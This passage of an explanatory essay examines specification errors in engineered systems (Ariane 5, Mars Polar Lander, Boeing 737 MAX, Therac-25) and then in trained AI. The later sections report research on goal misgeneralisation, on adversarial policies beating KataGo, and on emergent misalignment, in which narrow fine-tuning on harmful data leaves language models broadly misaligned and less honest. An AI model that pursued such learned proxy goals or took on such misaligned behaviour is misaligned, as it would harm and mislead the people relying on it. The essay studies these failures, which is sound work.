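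The engineers had checked every operation that could cause an overflow, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The reasons weren't given in the source code, so outside reviewers had little chance to question them.

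The partners in the project had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier therefore never tested the unit on an Ariane 5 flight path, though its tests were otherwise rigorous. Later, engineers simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software models in place of the two units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified and partly because the simulator couldn't produce precise enough signals.

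So the real software was not run with the new trajectory until launch day, and repeating either test would not have changed that. When investigators later ran the software with that trajectory on a computer, it failed just as it had in flight. Lions says that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would also have exposed the failure.

A proof that the conversion never overflows would have required a precondition limiting the horizontal bias. Writing down that limit would have let reviewers question it, and Lions recommends identifying all such implicit assumptions in the flight software. But if an engineer had taken the limit from Ariane 4, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have exploded. Hollander, who calls the mistake a "reuse bug", says that specification errors often appear in improved versions of a product and that engineers therefore need to verify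 each version fully. Full verification helps only if they also revise the specification, because Ariane 5's navigation unit could have passed repeated checks against the old one.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. To save money, the project had designed the lander not to transmit during the descent, so there is no data from its last minutes. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, considered 33 ways the lander could have failed and found seven plausible. It concluded that the engines had most probably shut down too early, and that there was little doubt about this.

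The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. They also must not stop before touchdown. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and two positive readings in a row counted as a landing. In simplified form, the logic looked like this:

```
every 10 ms, for each leg:
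    if the last two readings are both positive:
        landed = true
    if landed and sensor_good and below_40_m:
        stop engines

once, at 40 m:
    if the last two readings are both positive:
        sensor_good = false
    below_40_m = true
```

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor give a false signal. According to JPL, these signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes does. When a signal covers two readings, `landed` becomes true, and nothing sets it back to false. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checks for a stuck sensor. The false signal has ended by then, so the sensor passes the check and the software shuts off the engines. The lander falls the rest of the way,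 hitting the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

A sentence in the system requirements should have prevented this by forbidding the software to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40. It was meant to guard against false signals, but it didn't include that reason. When engineers transferred the requirements to the software specification, they left this sentence out and kept the rest. They also kept a requirement to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions. The software was therefore already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

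The programmers' specification in effect treated two positive readings from a good sensor as a landing. This was adequate only if a good sensor never gave two positive readings in the air, and some of the project's engineers had evidence that it could. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Reviewers went through the landing code two weeks later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the meeting.

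The programmers tested the software against its specification, so their tests couldn't check a requirement that was missing from it. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) notes that the test plans didn't require immunity to brief false signals either. The testers did try a sensor that was permanently stuck on. The software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design.

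Engineers came closer to finding the problem in June 1998, when they unfolded the lander's legs with the landing software running. A mistake in a wiring diagram had disconnected the sensors, so the software received no signal from them. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors now worked, but they didn't unfold the legs again. After the loss of a sister spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed ways the landing could fail, including a false touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described the software and its tests to the team, and the description left them with no concerns.

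An engineer eventually found the flaw by accident while testing the lander planned for 2001. He pressed too early on a button that simulated touchdown, let go when he noticed his mistake, and was surprised to see the engines shut down. The fix was one line that sets `landed` to false before each check. When engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander at Martian temperatures, at least one leg gave a long enough signal in each of two tests.

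It is still an inference that this flaw destroyed the lander. Even if that inference is wrong, the case is evidence that a latent design mistake can survive extensive testing, because the flaw was in the software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor's reading of the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was above a threshold, MCAS adjusted the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer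 again.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high on the first aircraft and about 59 degrees too high on the second. MCAS, part of the flight-control software, responded to these readings as its designers had specified.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigation agency, describes how Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Boeing rated this hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels that determine how strict a system's safety requirements are. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure that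 includes switching off the stabilizer's motor.

Boeing tested this assumption with pilots in a flight simulator. Engineers made the simulated stabilizer move as fast and as far as MCAS could move it, but they didn't simulate any cause for the movement. On a real flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. It also makes the speeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit disagree, which triggers more alerts. The pilots in the accidents therefore faced several problems at once, instead of the single problem tested in the simulator. The Lion Air crew started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and never identified the stabilizer as the problem.

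In practice, the test covered only causes that have no other symptoms, although Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the movement whatever the cause. Putting more pilots through the same simulation would not have revealed this limitation.

The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. After MCAS had activated several times, the captain switched off the stabilizer's motor, and the pilots adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but didn't fully counter its last few movements. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but by then the stabilizer was badly out of position and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. Flight recorder data suggest that the motor was on again about half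 a minute before the impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, which probably made it harder for the crews to respond.

The Indonesian investigators also blamed a badly calibrated sensor and said that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft. According to the German broadcaster DW, they said the assumptions were "consistent with current industry guidelines" but turned out to be incorrect. The NTSB noted that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to consider multiple alerts. Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its aircraft. A regulator checking this part of the safety assessment against the guidance would have found that it complied, because the guidance had the same gap.

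Safety engineers often recommend writing assumptions down, which would probably have helped with Ariane 5. On the Mars lander, someone wrote down the right safeguard, but someone else failed to copy it. Boeing wrote down its assumption and tested it, but under conditions that made the assumption seem more accurate than it was.

### Therac-25 and the blurred line

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. It is probably the best-known case of lethal software, but most of what is known about its software points to implementation bugs. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events and described two programming errors.

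The machine could treat patients with electrons directly or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, one part of the program could miss the change. According to Entropic Thoughts, a fast typist could reliably turn on the high-power beam in electron mode. The other error involved a one-byte counter, which returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine. In the program, zero meant that the position of the equipment in the beam didn't need to be checked.

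No sensible specification would require either behaviour. A programmer could in principle have found both errors by studying the code, without knowing anything about patients. Ariane 5's engineers studied their code and correctly identified the risky conversion, but they could not have seen that it would overflow without knowing how the new rocket would fly.

The Therac-25 accidents involved design mistakes as well as coding errors. Leveson and Turner found that the previous model, the Therac-20, had a related software error that hurt nobody, because independent hardware locks prevented the beam from firing. The manufacturer left these locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, so an error that had been harmless became deadly, much as on Ariane. The manufacturer's safety analysis also left out remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. There was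 so little written specification that it is hard to say exactly what the program departed from.

The Mars lander is harder still to classify. JPL says in its summary of possible failures that the software "was not properly implemented", while its detailed account emphasises the missing requirement. Both descriptions are defensible. The program followed the software specification when it reported a landing after two positive readings from a good sensor, so the flaw can be called a specification error. But the program also used the sensor data at high altitude, which the system requirements prohibited, so the flaw can also be called an implementation bug.

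In large projects, the same mistake can often be classed as a bug or a specification error, because one team produces the specification that another team works from. The engineers who wrote the lander's software specification were supposed to implement the system requirements, but they made a copying mistake. Similarly, Ariane's supplier followed its instructions when it made the processor stop after an error, but many programmers would call the unprotected conversion a bug. Lions attributes the loss to "specification and design errors in the software", which covers both. Classifying a mistake therefore requires stating which document counts as the specification and which part of the system it describes. To judge whether testing could have found the mistake, it is usually most useful to treat the document that the testers worked from as the specification. By that standard, the lander's flaw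 was a specification error.

### Three surveys with three answers

Four famous cases show that such accidents happen, but not how common they are. Three older surveys are often cited on that question.

The British Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems in *Out of Control*, first published in 1995. It gave each incident one primary cause and assigned that cause to a stage in the system's life:

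| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Many textbooks cite the 44% figure, usually without the sample size. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, which they were not, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Assigning only one cause to each incident also probably makes the top row too large, because most accidents have several causes, and with hindsight an analyst can nearly always think of a sentence in the specification that would have prevented the accident. On the other hand, reusing Ariane 4's software in a new rocket might have been counted in the second row, although the mistake was a false assumption about the world.

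Robyn Lutz of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied errors that had not yet caused an accident. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), she examined 387 software errors that engineers had recorded while integrating and testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She traced each error that could have seriously affected the spacecraft back to its origin. These errors came mostly from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed in order to work, and from misunderstandings of how the software interacts with the rest of the system. Very few were coding mistakes inside a single module.

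Lutz's study is better evidence than a collection of disasters because she counted errors whether or not they would have caused one. It also shows that testing a whole system can reveal specification errors, since engineers found many of these errors that way. But her sample begins after programmers had tested the individual modules and removed many coding errors, so the remaining errors were bound to include a large share of misunderstandings. The sample also leaves out missing requirements that nobody noticed. Both spacecraft came from one laboratory, so her results may apply less well to other settings, such as a factory or a hospital.

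For *Computer-related Accidental Death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie collected reports of fatal accidents worldwide up to the end of 1992 in which computers had played a part. He estimated about 1,100 deaths, plus or minus about 1,000. He attributed more than 90% to problems in the interaction between people and computers, about 4% to physical faults and about 3% to software errors.

MacKenzie's finding that software errors of any kind account for only 3% is compatible with the other surveys, because he counted deaths instead of accidents and used different categories. In his count, one airliner crash outweighs dozens of industrial incidents. The surveys would probably also classify the mistake behind the 737 MAX crashes differently. MacKenzie would presumably put it under interaction between people and computers, because the pilots didn't respond to MCAS as expected. The Health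 and Safety Executive would more likely have blamed the specification, because it relied on that response. Lutz would probably have recorded a misunderstanding about how the software interacts with the rest of the aircraft.

In all three surveys, code that departed from its specification was a minor cause of serious trouble. The surveys give no consistent figure for specification errors, and their categories can't be converted into one another without going back to the individual cases. All three are more than 30 years old, and none includes a system built by machine learning.

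### Flaws that never met their trigger

Accident reports cover systems that failed, so they can't show how many other systems contain similar mistakes. Ariane 4, for example, flew with the same unprotected conversion and shutdown rule as Ariane 5, but neither caused an accident because the rocket's trajectory kept the converted number small. The software would now be considered a success if Europe had never built a faster rocket.

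The Mars lander investigation covered much more than the touchdown code, so it also found flaws that had no known effect, which rarely come to light. JPL found, for example, that the lander could fail to switch to its backup radio receiver, which it was supposed to do if no command arrived for a set time. After landing, the software first looked for a command received since touchdown, and if it found none, it skipped the rest of the routine. A receiver that broke during the descent would never receive a command, so this routine would never switch to the backup. (A separate sequence would probably have made the switch some days later.) Engineers had tested the routine several times, but each time they set up the fault by sending commands after the simulated landing, so they never tested the case in which no command had arrived since touchdown.

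JPL also listed at least five other software problems to correct before the next landing, including ones in the handling of radar data and the release of the parachute. Some were probably implementation bugs. None was necessarily the cause of the loss, and if the lander had survived, engineers might never have looked for most of them. So in the one case here where investigators searched widely, they found more flaws with no known effect than the one that probably destroyed the spacecraft. That ratio may not hold for other projects, because this one had about half the budget of the previous Mars landing, and much of its development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods.

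Hindsight is also a problem in these reports. JPL's report says that the development team's own reviews of the design and code could have found the errors in the receiver routine "if the right questions had been asked", but that is true of any error. Lions is more careful. He accepts that the reasons for leaving the real navigation units out of the simulations were technically valid, and notes that reviews in such a programme deal successfully with thousands of potential failures. Investigators naturally concentrate on the one that got through, and a reader can't tell from the report whether missing one in several thousand is a poor record or a very good one.

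The share of accidents blamed on specifications does not show how likely a specification is to contain a serious mistake. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many specifications are in use and how many of their assumptions are false, and none of the surveys counted either. The share can also rise without specifications getting worse. If better tools had prevented half of the 19 incidents that the Health and Safety Executive did not blame on the specification, the share blamed on it would have risen from 44% to about 61%, with the same 15 bad specifications. As testing and proof remove more implementation bugs, specification errors should account for a growing share of the remaining accidents.

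## Experiments on trained models that pass their tests and fail elsewhere

Researchers who study trained models can produce failures deliberately, whereas accident investigators learn about a false assumption only after it has caused damage and rarely know how many other systems share it. The researchers train a model, confirm that it scores well, change one feature of its surroundings and compare its behaviour before and after. The training code works in all of the experiments below, so any failure comes from the objective, the data or the learned rule.

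### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it collects more reward. Only the coin gave reward. The agent was trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at reaching the coin.

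The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

A tester who looked only at the score might have mistaken this failure for partial success. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often a player picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in a player's path. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

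More training of the same kind would not have helped. Let R be the reward the researchers chose, given for reaching the coin, and let R′ be a different reward, given for reaching the right-hand end.

1. In every training level the coin is at the end. A run that earns R therefore also earns R′, and a run that misses one misses the other.
2. The training program adjusts the agent using only what is on the screen, what the agent does and how much reward it gets. If someone had secretly replaced R with R′, all of these would have been the same, and so would every adjustment.
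3. Training for the coin therefore produces exactly the agent that training for the right-hand end would have produced. This is still true with a million levels instead of 100,000.
4. Fresh test levels from the same generator also have the coin at the end, so both rules get the same score there too.

Since the reward doesn't favour either rule, the outcome depends on which one this type of network and training method learn more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn whichever rule is simpler or succeeds more often along the way. "Go right" is presumably simpler than "find the coin", and the agent learned it consistently, whatever random numbers the training started from.

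The researchers also examined the agent's two parts, one that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different wrong rules, so a developer who examined the critic to find out what the agent was pursuing would have got the wrong answer.

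### Correct feedback and missing situations

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a correct specification is not enough. They use "specification" more narrowly than usual, to mean the feedback that designers give during training.

Designers also choose the training levels, and arguably, levels with the coin in only one place incompletely specify what they want. That seems fair, but it mostly changes what the mistake is called, since the reward formula is still correct.

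A more serious objection is that Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin in place to cause the failure. Their CoinRun experiment shows that such failures can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often they happen by accident. Shah and colleagues therefore included an agent that other researchers had trained for their own purposes, so that only the test was contrived. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner that did so. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, although its inputs showed the losses. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

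Another of their examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They gave it ten worked examples of asking a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" The prompt had correctly told the model, in plain English, to give the answer once all the values were known, but the model followed the pattern in the examples instead.

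Varied training data removes many of these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so the agent learned to value shields highly. In longer games, it kept collecting them after all the monsters were dead. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

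But it is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Developers also have to know what to vary. Anyone who has seen the agent run past the coin would think to vary the coin's position. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, and the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape and not colour. Training had never required them to decide, and more data can't settle the question until someone does.

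Sometimes the agent itself creates the new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop less. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every one. This is a small example of what Jackson warned about, that a new system changes the domain it works in.

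*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different remedy, changing the training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all levels. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000, an agent that always misses it there loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, and training that is only approximately optimal may never correct this. The alternative tries to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent got, so the unusual level counts fully however rare it is.

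The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average performance, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its experiments, training on randomly varied levels still led to the wrong goal, while the regret-based methods did better but didn't always find the ideal policy. These methods help with situations that are rare in training, but presumably not with situations that the level generator never produces, because the training program can't measure regret there.

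### Copies that differ only by chance

The CoinRun agents agreed on a wrong rule. In other cases chance decides which rule a model learns, because many rules fit the data about equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, and illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. At first nearly everyone can catch the disease, so the number of infected people, I, grows according to

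dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

where β is the rate at which one infected person infects others and D is how many days people stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose it is 0.3. That fits β = 0.4 with D = 10, and it fits β = 1.3 with D = 1 just as well. But with a ten-day infection about 40% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with a one-day infection about 3%. A program that fits the early counts may return either answer, depending on where its search started.

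A neural network has many more numbers to adjust, so there are many more ways to fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They used the same data and code for each copy and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values among other things. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, which shared a first round of training on a much bigger collection and differed in the last stage. They then ran stress tests on both groups, using pictures that were harder in some specific way. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

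| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of each classifier score almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the spread in scores among the ResNet copies is more than 20 times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary images gives almost no indication of its score on pixelated ones.

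The averages matter more than the spread, though. Pixelation lowered the ResNet copies' scores by about 56 points on average, and choosing the best seed would have recovered only a few of those points. The copies share most of this failure, so a developer could not have avoided it by training several and picking the best. The BiT averages are far higher on every stress test, which supports the view that larger models trained on more data generalise better. The BiT copies still vary, and on altered contrast they vary more than the ResNet copies.

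Chance made a much bigger difference in BERT, an early language model. The team ran the main training five times and the final training 20 times on each result, which produced 100 versions. All of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress test used sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to someone named by occupation, with enough context to tell without stereotypes. The researchers measured how closely each version's reliance on gender followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and on a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Choosing the most accurate version would therefore have left its reliance on stereotypes more or less to chance.

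The medical results are weaker. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). For a model that classifies skin conditions, the researchers checked four skin types and found variation that looked systematic in only one (p = 0.03). One such result in four checks could easily be due to chance, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

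D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for every required behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover, but this helps only with behaviours that somebody has thought to list.

### A champion that loses to a bad player

Failures of this kind seem hard to find in Go programs. The rules are exact, the objective (winning) is exactly what the designers want, and the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. They learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, which might be expected to have removed their weaknesses.

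Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the opponent's own moves as training data. The opponent could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that with a hand-written rule and trained again.

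The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With KataGo set to search 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With KataGo searching ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

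The opponent plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which should make a professional practically unbeatable.

KataGo had therefore learned a wrong rule for judging whether ring-shaped groups are safe. Self-play did not correct it, presumably because a strong player has no reason to aim for such positions. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none had found the weakness.

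KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first) from positions where the trick was under way. After this training, the original opponent lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at a modest search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, might have learned a local rule for group safety that fails on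 large groups. The table gives the results of attacks trained against each version, including a figure for the December 2023 network taken from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
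| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't a fair ranking of the defences, because the attackers spent different amounts of computing on each. They do show that the ring trick, which the researchers call a cyclic attack, worked against every version. It worked on the vision transformer too, so the convolutional network was probably not the cause, which leaves self-play as a likely cause. The December 2023 network also had an unrelated weakness. An attacker that got it to give away two stones at a bad moment won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

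These experiments give reason to expect less of varied training data. Adding examples of a known attack is an easy way to stop it, but KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning what a human beginner picks up from a short explanation. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the research, KataGo's developer pointed out that the number of different ring situations is combinatorially large, so an attacker that finds one gains little by looking for others. The defences did make attacks harder. After the arms race, one freshly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

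A weakness like this hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, since the positions almost never arise. But it is a serious problem wherever someone gains by causing a failure, because an attacker can deliberately create rare situations every time.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a language model given further training on a narrow task, such as writing computer code with security holes, could behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to that task. They called this emergent misalignment.

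*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. None of the model's answers to the test questions counted as misaligned before it was trained further on risky financial data, but 40.7% did afterward. Its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

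The financial examples don't determine how the model should answer questions about other subjects, just as the CoinRun levels didn't determine what to do about a coin in the middle. The examples are consistent with a model that gives bad advice only about money and with one that gives bad advice about everything. Here, though, the researchers deliberately chose harmful data. A careful company would try to filter out such data, so the experiment is better evidence of what bad data does than of how often good data produces a bad model. Still, it means that a developer can't judge the effect of new training data by testing only the subject it covers.

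Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules on one narrow task, but found no strong example of a model that fitted the examples equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. That would suggest that this kind of training normally produces the broad rule, rather than the random seed determining it, as in D'Amour's experiments. They also found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training, when it had read only the test question, could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. If this holds up, some of the damage might be predictable before the training.

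The percentages are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the misalignment rate changes substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that a single rate can't distinguish harmful intent from a general loss of ability. But the effect appears in many model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that change the model only slightly, so using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent it.

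Attempts to repair these models have also had mixed results. In the Llama experiment, the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. One version of this method raised the model's honesty score to 79.4%, well above its starting level, but 24.2% of its answers to the broader questions were still misaligned, which a test of honesty alone would not have shown.

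### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small, but in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent language models. They used 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but keep the same logic. The team asked each question six times.

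They report the usual single-try accuracy and a much stricter score for consistency, which estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers in a row. If a model got question j right c_j times out of six, its score for the family is

∏ C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4), multiplied over the four questions

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers out of c. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and slips once in six on the fourth. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. Its consistency score is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

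The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had 68.7% and 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to use abilities that the models have, but this doesn't look quite right for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and got at least one correct answer in four tries on 97.9%, so repeating a question hardly ever changed the outcome. Its failures came mostly from about a dozen questions that it almost always got wrong, which makes them more like latent design mistakes than random slips. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from inconsistent answers.

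The researchers selected only questions that at least one model from a panel failed at least once in four tries, so the scores are a poor measure of how often these models fail on everyday requests. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so selection alone does not explain most of the failures.

The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try score, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. People and models do make different mistakes. Among the candidate questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematical tasks, while the models did the reverse. Testers who look for a model's weaknesses by imagining what people find difficult will therefore tend to look in the wrong places.

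About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting partly overlapping objects. These are failures of ability and provide little evidence about wrong goals. The errors most similar to the CoinRun failure made up about 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a famous riddle although the question had changed a key condition. These shares are approximate because an AI model assigned the causes, and a second model agreed with it in only 84% of cases.

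Newer and larger models generally did better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on consistency, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. There were exceptions, such as Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon, which beat the larger Gemini 4 Carbon by 85.8% to 80.5%. Letting a model reason for longer also helps, but mostly with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on pictures only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

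Different companies' models often fail on the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Of the 108 attempts at that question, 78 were wrong, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. The researchers had checked that the question was clear and that its logic matched the others. A developer who has several companies' models vote on each answer would therefore face the same problem that Knight and Leveson found with their program versions.

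## Failures of AI systems already in use

People who investigate a failure of a system already in use have to work out afterwards which situation was new and which part of the system handled it badly, whereas the researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew what they had changed. The best accounts come from crash investigators, regulators and developers. Developers have the most complete logs, but they also have a reason to present them favourably.

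### The pedestrian in Tempe

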